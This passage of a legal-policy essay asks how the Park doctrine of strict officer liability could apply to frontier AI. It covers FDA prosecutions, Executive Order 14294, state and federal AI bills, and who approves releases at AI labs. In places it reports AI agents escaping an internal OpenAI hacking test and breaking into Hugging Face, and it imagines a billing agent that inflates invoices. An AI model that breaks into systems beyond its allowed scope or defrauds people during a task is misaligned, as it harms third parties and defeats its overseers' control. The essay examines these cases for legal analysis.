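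So fault mattered a great deal in the DeCosters' case, but only at sentencing, where prosecutors did not have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. That may be the most important practical effect of strict liability in these cases. A guilty plea establishes guilt but not what the officer knew, and the judge then decides how blameworthy the officer was under a lower standard of proof.

On appeal, the DeCosters argued that due process forbids any prison term for a crime they did not know was happening. The lead opinion rejected this for several reasons. It said that under *Park* an officer is liable for his own failure, not vicariously for somebody else's act. It also considered the three-month sentences short, and the Eighth Circuit had already held that even a one-year maximum is "relatively small." A misdemeanour conviction did not make the DeCosters felons, and the record mentioned no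 further civil sanctions against them. The Purdue executives did face further civil sanctions.

Judge Raymond Gruender, concurring, wrote that prison for purely vicarious liability would raise serious due process concerns. He noted that the few courts that had considered the question had all found such sentences unconstitutional. He voted to uphold the prison terms because the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, thought no precedent supported prison without some measure of a guilty mind. He stressed the prosecutors' concession about knowledge and pointed out that the company had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs when the FDA alerted it.

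Beam was right that nobody had proved the DeCosters knew about the contaminated eggs, but he gave little weight to Bennett's finding that they knew about the bribes. Because both judges in the majority relied on negligence, the case is weak authority for imprisoning an officer who took reasonable care. The Supreme Court declined to hear the DeCosters' appeal in 2017.

The ruling also suggests that a strict-liability AI misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year would have fairly good legal support, at least in the Eighth Circuit, while a strict-liability felony would have much weaker support. The lead opinion contrasted the DeCosters' case with *United States v. Wulff* (1985), in which the Sixth Circuit decided that a felony carrying up to two years in prison was not a relatively small penalty. Most people would expect a law about mass-casualty risks from AI to carry more than two years.

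### Indivior: a chief executive and somebody else's data

Shaun Thaxter's conviction comes closest to punishing an executive for his position alone. For more than a decade he was the top executive at Indivior, which sold Suboxone Film, an opioid-based treatment for opioid addiction. In 2019 a grand jury indicted the company on 28 felony counts over its marketing of the drug. Thaxter pleaded guilty the next year to a single misdemeanour for failing to prevent and correct the sending of false data to the Massachusetts Medicaid programme in 2011 and 2012. The data wrongly suggested that the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children in the state.

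According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, prosecutors alleged that Thaxter had some early involvement in Indivior's relationship with the programme, but not that he played any part in sending the data. A medical affairs manager had sent it. Prosecutors also noted in the charging document that Thaxter had approved a corrective letter in 2015. In October 2020 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit $500,000. Timothy Baxter, Indivior's global medical director, entered a similar plea over the same data.

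Thaxter may have gone to prison for somebody else's misleading figures. However, Ropes & Gray raises the possibility that the plea papers reflect a negotiated settlement and that investigators' unpublished files show he was more directly involved, which would make his case more like the Synthes case than it appears.

### Magellan: a case about knowledge

Lawyers sometimes misclassify cases as prosecutions under the Park doctrine. Magellan Diagnostics made devices that measure lead in blood, one of which accounted for more than half of all American blood lead tests from 2013 to 2017. The devices had a fault that produced falsely low readings, and three executives concealed it from customers and the FDA. The government charged them with felonies, and the case depended on what they knew. *United States v. Winslow*, by Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, nevertheless presents their prosecution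 as an example of the government's continued reliance on *Park*.

All three pleaded guilty in March 2025. Amy Winslow, the former chief executive, and Hossein Maleknia, the former chief operating officer, admitted to felony misbranding with intent to defraud and mislead. Reba Daoust, who had run quality assurance and regulatory affairs, admitted to making false statements. The judge delayed sentencing to hear evidence on whether to sentence them for fraud or for misleading the FDA. *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) lists the sentences, which the three received in October and November. Winslow received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and Maleknia nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. Daoust received a year of probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600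 fine.

| Executives | Conviction | Evidence of knowledge | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officers of Purdue Frederick | Misdemeanour misbranding (2007 pleas) | None admitted; they admitted having authority to prevent it | No prison; $34.5 million given up; 12-year exclusion, whose length an appeals court rejected |
| Three executives of Synthes | Misdemeanour, over illegal bone-cement tests | No knowing violation admitted; at least one took part in the decisions | Five to nine months in prison |
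| Jack and Peter DeCoster, Quality Egg | Misdemeanour, for shipping adulterated eggs | No proof that they knew the eggs were contaminated; the judge found that they knew of bribery | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Shaun Thaxter, Indivior | Misdemeanour misbranding | No role alleged in sending the false data | Six months in prison; $100,000 fine; $500,000 forfeiture |
| Three executives of Magellan Diagnostics (not a true Park case) | Felony misbranding (two); false statements (one) | Knowledge admitted | Home detention for all three; fines of $600 to $20,000 |

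On paper, the Magellan executives committed much more serious crimes than Thaxter or the DeCosters, yet they stayed out of prison. The five cases show that classifying a crime as a misdemeanour does not guarantee a milder sentence. But they involved different judges and different harms, so they cannot show that strict liability is punished more harshly than deceit.

Every executive in the table pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether an officer was powerless to prevent a violation. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these cases about how the impossibility defence works in practice.

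### How prosecutors choose

A *Park* case usually starts inside the FDA. Staff refer it to the agency's criminal investigators, and the Justice Department makes the final decision. Since February 2011 the FDA's manual has listed factors for staff to consider before recommending a misdemeanour prosecution. They start with the official's position, relationship to the violation and authority to prevent or correct it. Knowledge and participation may also be relevant. Staff should then ask:

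- whether the violation harmed the public or could have
- whether it was obvious
- whether it was part of a pattern or followed earlier warnings
- whether it was widespread
- whether it was serious
- how strong the legal and factual case is
- whether prosecution is a prudent use of the agency's resources

The FDA adds that the factors do not bind it and that a case may go forward when some are missing. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) therefore criticized them as "not really criteria at all." That seems fair as a criticism of their legal force, since a defendant cannot get a charge dismissed by citing the list, but the factors still give some idea of whom the agency would pursue. An AI regulator using the same list would be more likely to pursue an executive who released a model despite repeated warnings about missing tests than one whose staff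 ran every test and missed something.

Lawyers who have worked on these cases say that prosecutors mostly use the misdemeanour as a bargaining tool. Former federal prosecutors wrote on the McGuireWoods blog Subject to Inquiry in June 2025 that the Justice Department has not typically pursued "pure" strict liability cases against people who lacked criminal intent. Prosecutors usually have at least some evidence of a felony. The defence points to weaknesses in that evidence or other mitigating facts, and both sides settle on the misdemeanour to spare the executive a felony record and the government the risk of losing at trial. Ropes & Gray says prosecutors also hold back because a conviction based only on an officer's position is more likely to be overturned on appeal.

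This account comes from defence firms, and plea bargaining hides much of the evidence that would confirm or refute it. Still, it fits the Synthes and DeCoster cases well, though not every case. FDA Law Blog has described at least one "old style" prosecution in which the government charged company officials without alleging that they had meant to break the law.

If the former prosecutors are right, strict liability has mainly been a fallback for cases where prosecutors suspect fault but might not be able to prove it. Careful, honest executives are then fairly safe, but only because prosecutors choose to leave them alone, which *Park* does not require them to do. Ropes & Gray also notes that the prospect of jail on so little proof gives the government significant leverage in plea talks, and innocent executives face that pressure too.

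### Executive Order 14294

Federal policy has since turned against this kind of prosecution. In *Executive Order 14294*, issued on May 9, 2025, President Trump (2025) called strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead. He wrote that criminal prosecution is most appropriate for people who know or can be presumed to know what a regulation requires and willingly choose not to comply.

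The order also required each agency to publish, within a year, a list of the regulations it can enforce with criminal penalties and the state of mind (mens rea) that each requires. New regulations of this kind should state a mens rea requirement for every element of the offence. Any proposed rule that imposes strict liability has to go through the White House review reserved for significant regulations. Before referring a case for prosecution, agencies should consider the harm, the defendant's potential gain, the defendant's expertise, and any evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

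The order defines a "criminal regulatory offense" as a federal regulation enforceable by a criminal penalty. Congress created the food and drug misdemeanour by statute, so on a literal reading much of the order does not apply to a violation of the Act itself, such as Park's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has taken a similar position about its own rules, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Outlines Criminal Referrals to Curb Overcriminalization in Safety Rules*. Lawyers in the field still expect the order to affect food and drug cases. Food Safety News (2025) discussed the order together with the misdemeanour, which it called one of the few true strict liability crimes in federal law.

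Trump also exempted enforcement of immigration law and of "laws or regulations related to national security or defense." Like most executive orders, this one gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court.

HIPAA Journal reports that HHS adopted the order's referral factors in June 2025. That November, the Department of Justice circulated guidance to help agencies identify which regulations count. In its report under the order, HHS (2026) identified 26 criminal regulatory offences, seven of them FDA offences with strict liability. HHS said that criminal enforcement should prioritise intentional, knowing or willful misconduct and that it would "evaluate alternatives" to strict liability where appropriate. This commits HHS only to considering alternatives, and the misdemeanour remains law.

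The Justice Department's reorganisation may matter as much as the order. The department dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had supervised food and drug prosecutions, and divided the work between two other units. Ropes & Gray wrote in a January 2026 review that many experienced lawyers and investigators left the department and the FDA in 2025.

Practitioners disagree about the order's likely effect. Ropes & Gray thinks it could significantly reduce the number of criminal food and drug cases. The former prosecutors at McGuireWoods expect that the government may bring more felony charges if it can no longer settle for a misdemeanour. On that view, the order would spare a few executives who knew nothing and expose others to harsher charges. The convictions of individuals that Ropes & Gray highlights from 2025 rest on fraud, false statements or intent to mislead. This could mean that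 prosecutors had stopped using the misdemeanour against executives, but they used it so rarely before that any year's convictions would look roughly the same.

### What the order would mean for a federal AI offence

An executive order cannot stop Congress from passing a statute, so Congress could still make it a strict liability crime to authorize the release of a frontier model without required tests. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and under current policy it would probably look for evidence that the executive knew of the violation. Prosecutors might then never use the offence, or use it only in plea bargains.

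The order would have more effect if Congress left the details to a regulator, as it probably would for something as technical as model testing. A regulator that wanted strict liability would have to justify the rule to the White House, as agencies now must.

The national-security exemption might provide a way around this. Tests for whether a model can help build biological weapons or break into critical computer systems arguably concern national security, and the order does not define the term. A law aimed at those dangers would be more likely to qualify for the exemption than one about ordinary product safety, especially if Congress stated the national-security purpose in the law.

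A later president could also revoke the order. It revives and expands a policy that Trump adopted in the last days of his first term and that President Biden revoked in May 2021, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). An AI executive could therefore approve a release while one administration discourages these prosecutions and face charges under the next, if the time limit for bringing them has not run out. The order covers only federal agencies, so if a state made officers strictly liable for frontier AI releases, its prosecutors could bring cases regardless of federal policy.

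## What the company would have to violate first

Under the Park doctrine, an officer is liable for the company's violation, so prosecutors must first show that the company broke the law. Park's company, Acme, had done so by holding contaminated food for sale. No American law appears to make it a crime for a company to release a frontier model, however dangerous the model turns out to be. A legislature that wanted to hold executives strictly liable would therefore first have to decide what to prohibit companies from doing.

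The law could punish the company for skipping a required step, such as a test or a report, or for releasing a model without government approval. It could also punish the company for harm the model causes.

### Skipping a required step

Existing state laws all require procedures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier AI rules should focus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks.

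California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk. (The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.) They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework.

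The state attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no criminal penalties and does not make officers liable. For most of these duties, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law or was careless. The main exception is the ban on false statements, which does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

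SB 53 already imposes something close to strict liability for missing required steps, though only on companies and only in civil law. To create an offence like the one in United States v. Park, California would have to make the violations crimes and hold officers liable for them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's approach.

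Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could help a prosecutor a great deal, because it would create an independent record of which tests a company had skipped. The duties fall on the developer, as in the other two states.

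California came closer to criminal liability for executives with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to certify each year that they were complying with its safety rules. An early version required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models, but perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an officer who made an honest mistake would not have been guilty. Wiener removed the clause in August 2024, among other concessions, and left only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill that September.

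The clause would have named a responsible officer, as a Park-style statute would, but it still required a guilty mind. If the bill's opponents found even that unacceptable, an offence without this requirement would probably be harder to pass, although the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 have since changed the politics.

### Releasing without approval

None of the three state laws requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

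Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

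If the regulator can only block a model, a release is lawful until the regulator objects, so the company breaks the law only by defying an order. A chief executive would nearly always know about such an order, so strict liability would add little. If the company needs approval first, a release is unlawful until the regulator agrees, so the company can break the law by mistake.

Suppose the regulator approves a model in March. In April an engineer puts a further-trained version online under the same name, and nobody tells the chief executive that the new version needed its own approval. The executive would probably be innocent under an ordinary criminal statute but could be guilty under *Park*, because a chief executive usually has the power to set up a check that catches unapproved versions. The executive could also be guilty under *Park* if a subordinate invented the test results that won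 the approval, provided the law treated such an approval as invalid.

American drug law already has a similar offence. Section 331 prohibits shipping a new drug without FDA approval, so the misdemeanour in Park's case covers it. The MONITOR Act would therefore give a Park-style offence a more familiar starting point than the other frontier AI bills would. But the analogy depends on a clear definition of a new model, because AI companies often retrain a model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools, whereas a drug's formula stays fixed after approval.

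Other bills would create similar violations but punish them with financial penalties. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers take part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation.

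### A ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their bill of the same name, describes the heaviest sentence in any of these proposals. Any person who attempts to violate or get around the bill's prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolution. The bill would ban superintelligent systems outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established rules and a process for reviewing models.

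The sponsors' summary does not mention a state of mind. It compares the penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the federal ban on atomic weapons applies to people who "knowingly participate" in making or acquiring them. Attempt also ordinarily requires intent. If the final text did not mention intent, a court following *Staples* would probably take the 20-year maximum as a strong sign that Congress did not mean to punish people who did not know the facts.

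The definition would also be hard to apply. It covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or could easily be modified to do so. Current models already outperform most people at many tasks. Experts might testify on both sides about whether a model met the definition, and under strict liability it would not matter if an executive sincerely believed that the model fell short.

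### Hacking by AI agents, and why existing law fits badly

A prosecutor who wanted to charge an AI company today would probably look first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents would make them read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

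The law's intent requirement makes it hard to charge the companies. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that nobody at OpenAI or the other companies asked the agents to attack anyone. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under the current statute.

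Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, took the opposite view in the same article, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known its agents might do this. This argument has some merit, but it seems to prove recklessness more than intent, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into other people's systems without having decided to break into Hugging Face.

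The Act contains a recklessness clause, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests it could apply. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and a limited link to the outside world. A prosecutor could call that a reckless disregard of a known risk. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the break-in itself must still be intentional.

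Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. The case helps prosecutors less than it might seem to, because Morris wrote the program to get into other people's computers and the court still required proof that he intended the unauthorized access. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

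The difficulty remains when prosecutors charge the company instead of a person, because a company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives the example of a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise billing income without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts to exaggerate the treatments on its invoices. If an employee had done this knowingly, both the employee and the hospital would have committed health care fraud. But no human knowingly did anything wrong, so it is unclear whose intent would count as the hospital's.

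Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed a way to close this gap. *Employed Algorithms* (2023) argues that the law should treat an algorithm as a company's employee for purposes of liability if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for criminal or civil harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for a human employee. An earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), addresses intent more directly, arguing that courts should sometimes treat a company as intending the decisions its automated systems reach.

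The proposal fits the Hugging Face break-in well. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers for its own purposes, so it both controlled them and benefited from them. The proposal fits released models less well. When a customer's agent breaks into a bank, the customer chose the task, the developer designed the safeguards, and both profit. If the developer released the weights for download, it may have no control left.

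Even where the proposal fits, it makes only the company guilty. The hacking law has no clause on responsible corporate officers. If Congress added one and kept the requirement of intent, prosecutors would probably still have to prove the officer's own guilty mind, as they have to prove an officer's knowledge in a Clean Water Act felony. A court might treat the agent's intent as OpenAI's, but treating it as Sam Altman's would be a much larger step.

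### New offences for causing harm

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy propose to amend the hacking law. Their bill, announced on October 1, 2026, has separate rules for operators and developers of AI agents. The fullest press account of its fault requirements is a Taiwanese news report in Chinese, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). According to the report, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The standard for operators involves knowledge and recklessness, but the report doesn't make clear how the two combine. Both groups would face criminal and civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases.

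"Should have known" is a negligence standard. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a test somewhat harder for prosecutors to meet. Roll Call reported that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so an executive who never thought about it might escape a charge of recklessness but not one of negligence.

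The knowledge half of the developer's test would rarely help an executive at a frontier company, because these companies test whether their models can hack, and several have disclosed break-ins by their own agents. The outcome of a trial would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence even if its agent did enormous damage. This makes the bill closer to an offence of failing to prevent a crime, which is quite different from *Park*.

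The sponsors clearly want executives to worry about prison. Murphy promised in a press release headline to make AI developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time," according to Targeted News Service. Only individuals can go to prison, so Murphy must expect the bill to reach them, but it is less clear which ones. If the bill covers only people who personally develop or operate an agent, it could apply to an engineer but not to the chief executive. Congress could avoid that by explicitly covering responsible corporate officers, as it did in the Clean Water Act.

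Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a broader state law on September 8, 2026. The most detailed description is in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026), but the bylines on the site that published it appear to be AI-generated, so its details should be read with some caution. According to the article, the law would apply to companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings when the system takes part in a crime. Convicted companies could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of business.

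The proposal builds on Florida's rule that a person who helps with a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. Ordinarily, a helper is guilty only if they intended the crime. No AI company intends its chatbot to help a murderer. Florida would therefore have to drop the intent requirement for AI companies or replace it with another test, such as whether the company failed to fix a known loophole, which the proposal also mentions.

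Other sponsors have also kept the requirement of a guilty mind. The proposed GUARD Act would make it a crime for companies to "knowingly" offer minors AI companions that produce sexual content, according to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. Ohm did urge Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, but Ohm's examples of existing law that could hold them accountable were mostly civil.

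The table compares the measures on frontier models and AI agents as of early December 2026. A dash means the accounts discussed above do not settle the point.

| Measure and status | The company's violation | State of mind | Penalty, and who faces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Missing or false reports; not following its own framework | None for most duties; reasonable good-faith statements excused | Up to $1 million per violation, civil; developer |
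| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Missing frameworks or incident reports | – | Up to $1 million for a first violation; developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar, plus missing audits from 2028 | – | Amount –; developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Releasing a model the regulator has blocked | – | – |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Releasing an advanced model without approval | – | – |
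| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Releasing a blocked model; exceeding limits on capability growth | – | Liability to injured third parties; developer |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Deploying without complying with federal testing | – | $1 million a day; developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Disobeying an order to shut down or slow a model | – | Up to $20 million per violation; developer |
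| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Building or deploying superintelligence; advanced development during the pause | – | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals; "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | Developers: knew or should have known, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil; sponsors say executives could face prison |
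| Florida proposal | A model's part in a crime | – | Fines, restitution, monitoring, suspension; company |

None of these accounts describes a clause that would make an officer guilty because of their position. The full text of a federal bill could still contain one, and sponsors often rewrite penalty clauses before a vote.

### Can "unsafe" be a crime?

Food law works partly because people broadly agree on what contaminated food is. The statute's wording is fairly loose, but the FDA has spent decades making the standard concrete. It publishes the levels of unavoidable defects at which it will act, such as an average of one rodent hair per 100 grams of peanut butter. A warehouse manager can find out what inspectors look for and check for it before they arrive.

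Nobody has a settled test for whether a model is unsafe. Suppose a model gives a biology student somewhat better advice about growing a dangerous virus than a search engine would. Whether that makes it unsafe depends on how much better the advice is, how well the safeguards stop people from getting it, and who is likely to try. Reasonable experts could disagree about each. The answer can also change after release if somebody finds a new way around the safeguards or connects the model to better tools.

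This uncertainty is also a legal problem, because a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids violates due process. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down part of a Pennsylvania abortion law that exposed doctors to criminal liability if they misjudged whether a fetus might be viable, a question on which experts could differ. The Court found the standard vague and thought the lack of a mens rea requirement made the problem worse. It has since overruled the abortion decisions behind the case, but the reasoning about vagueness does not depend on them. An executive who must judge whether a model is "unsafe" is in much the same position as those doctors.

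Legislators could use a standard like "unreasonable risk," which appeared in the first version of the RAISE Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI firms, which would have a similar effect. Courts have long experience with such standards. But to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a jury more or less has to decide whether a careful company would have taken it, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the company was at fault. The officer could then be strictly liable for the company's negligence. This rule is coherent and milder than it sounds, but in each trial experts would argue over the release decision before a jury that already knew it had ended badly.

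A numerical threshold would be clearer. The law could forbid the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a test of bioweapons knowledge. But such tests go out of date quickly, and a high score does not show how much a model would help in practice. A regulator could update the threshold, but federal policy now discourages new regulations that carry strict criminal liability.

Offences based on actual harm avoid some of this, because a jury can usually tell whether people died or a hospital's computers went down, but causation can be hard to prove. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own, the link to the company that ran it is fairly direct. But if a poisoner used a released model along with textbooks and advice from a friend, the prosecutor would have to show how much the model contributed. The officer also could not have checked for the violation on the day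 of the release, because the harm had not happened yet.

A missed test is much more like the rats in the warehouse. Suppose a law requires an outside laboratory to test whether each new frontier model can help with biological weapons, and the company must file the results two weeks before release. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether the company had complied, and the chief executive could check by refusing to sign until someone produced the filing. The violation would be complete before anyone was hurt, and a modest fine would not look absurd.

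Proving a violation is simple only if the law specifies the tests. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so a company that promises little has few commitments to violate. A promise of "rigorous" testing is hard to check, and a jury might have to decide whether three days of testing was rigorous. Quality Egg's food-safety plan was easier to judge because it described salmonella tests that the company never ran.

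False reports fall somewhere between a missed test and an unsafe model, because they can misstate facts or judgements. The number of trials a company ran is a fact, and a strict offence could cover a false number, much as the drug misdemeanour covered the false data in Shaun Thaxter's case. But many of the important statements in a safety report are judgements, such as that a model is unlikely to help a novice much. If a judgement turns out to be wrong, strict liability would punish the officer for a bad forecast and give companies a reason to make their reports vaguer. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith seems worth keeping for judgements, but not for facts about which tests the company ran.

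On balance, a missed test or a release without approval is a much better basis for strict officer liability than an unsafe model or a later catastrophe. The drawback is that executives whose company had run every required test would be innocent even if the model then contributed to deaths, so the law's effectiveness would be limited by the quality of the tests it required.

An offence tied to release would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to require steps before internal deployment too. SB 53 does a little of this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from internal use. A stricter law could require someone to check before any hacking test that the models cannot reach the internet. A missing check would be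 about as easy to prove as a missing test report.

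## Which executive would answer for a release, and what defence would remain

Prosecutors relied partly on a bylaw to prove that John Park had authority over his company's warehouses. In a case over an AI model, they would probably start with the developer's safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, lists internal and external oversight among the features developers' policies share.

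Prosecutors would look for the authorizing officer, the executive whose approval a model needs before the company releases it or deploys it internally. That person is much easier to identify at some companies than at others.

### Who approves a model

At OpenAI, the authorizing officer is Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he chose. Staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on the safeguards against them. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety framework it adopted in April 2025, the leadership can accept or reject this advice. An appendix defines the leadership as the chief executive or someone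 the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the appendix allows the board to reverse them.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, would help a prosecutor less. It makes two subsidiaries, one American and one Irish, responsible for compliance. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for internal use, but the framework does not identify who approves it. For details of how the company decides on deployment, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

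According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team remains. The dispute probably matters little to an officer's liability, because an executive who can reorganise the team can also make sure that somebody does its work. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors would be more suitable as witnesses in a prosecution than as defendants.

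The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to two executives, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the company's trust before deployment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer, leaving approval to appropriate corporate governance bodies and giving three internal councils as examples.

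| Company and document | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Staff; outside testers too for the most capable models | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff | Internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Staff | Not specified | One or more internal councils | Not specified |

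### Committees, directors and founders

Prosecutors in a *Park* case have to show who could have stopped the violation. They do not have to prove who took the decision, which committees make harder. The chief executive of Google DeepMind could presumably block a release that an internal council had approved, and the Ninth Circuit held in Thomas Iverson's case that authority counts even if the officer never uses it.

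*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes what business ethicists call the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. *Park* creates almost the opposite problem, because many people may have had enough power to be guilty and the prosecutor chooses among them.

People who only advise on a release are less exposed to liability. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can recommend against a release but cannot forbid it. A member who also runs security might be more exposed, because that job might have given them the power to fix the problem. The group's approval would not protect the chief executive, because delegation is not a defence in itself. If the chief executive overrode the group's objections, those objections would show knowledge of the risk and might support a more serious charge.

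It is less clear how the doctrine would treat directors. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on POLITICO's reporting, mentions a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, in which California required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Outside directors are not usually officers, but in James Hong's case the Fourth Circuit gave weight to his control of the company even though he had no title. A statute that covered everyone able to prevent a release could therefore reach directors who deal with the company only a few times a year. A legislature that does not want this should exclude them expressly.

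Anthropic splits control between a trust and its founders. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of its filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

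Neither the trustees nor the founders, acting as shareholders, can directly cancel next week's release. The trustees can elect new directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that is probably too slow and indirect to count as power to prevent a violation or correct it promptly. A founder who also works as an executive would answer as an executive. A founder who had left but still gave orders that everyone followed would be more like Iverson after his official retirement.

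### Internal deployment, open weights and modified models

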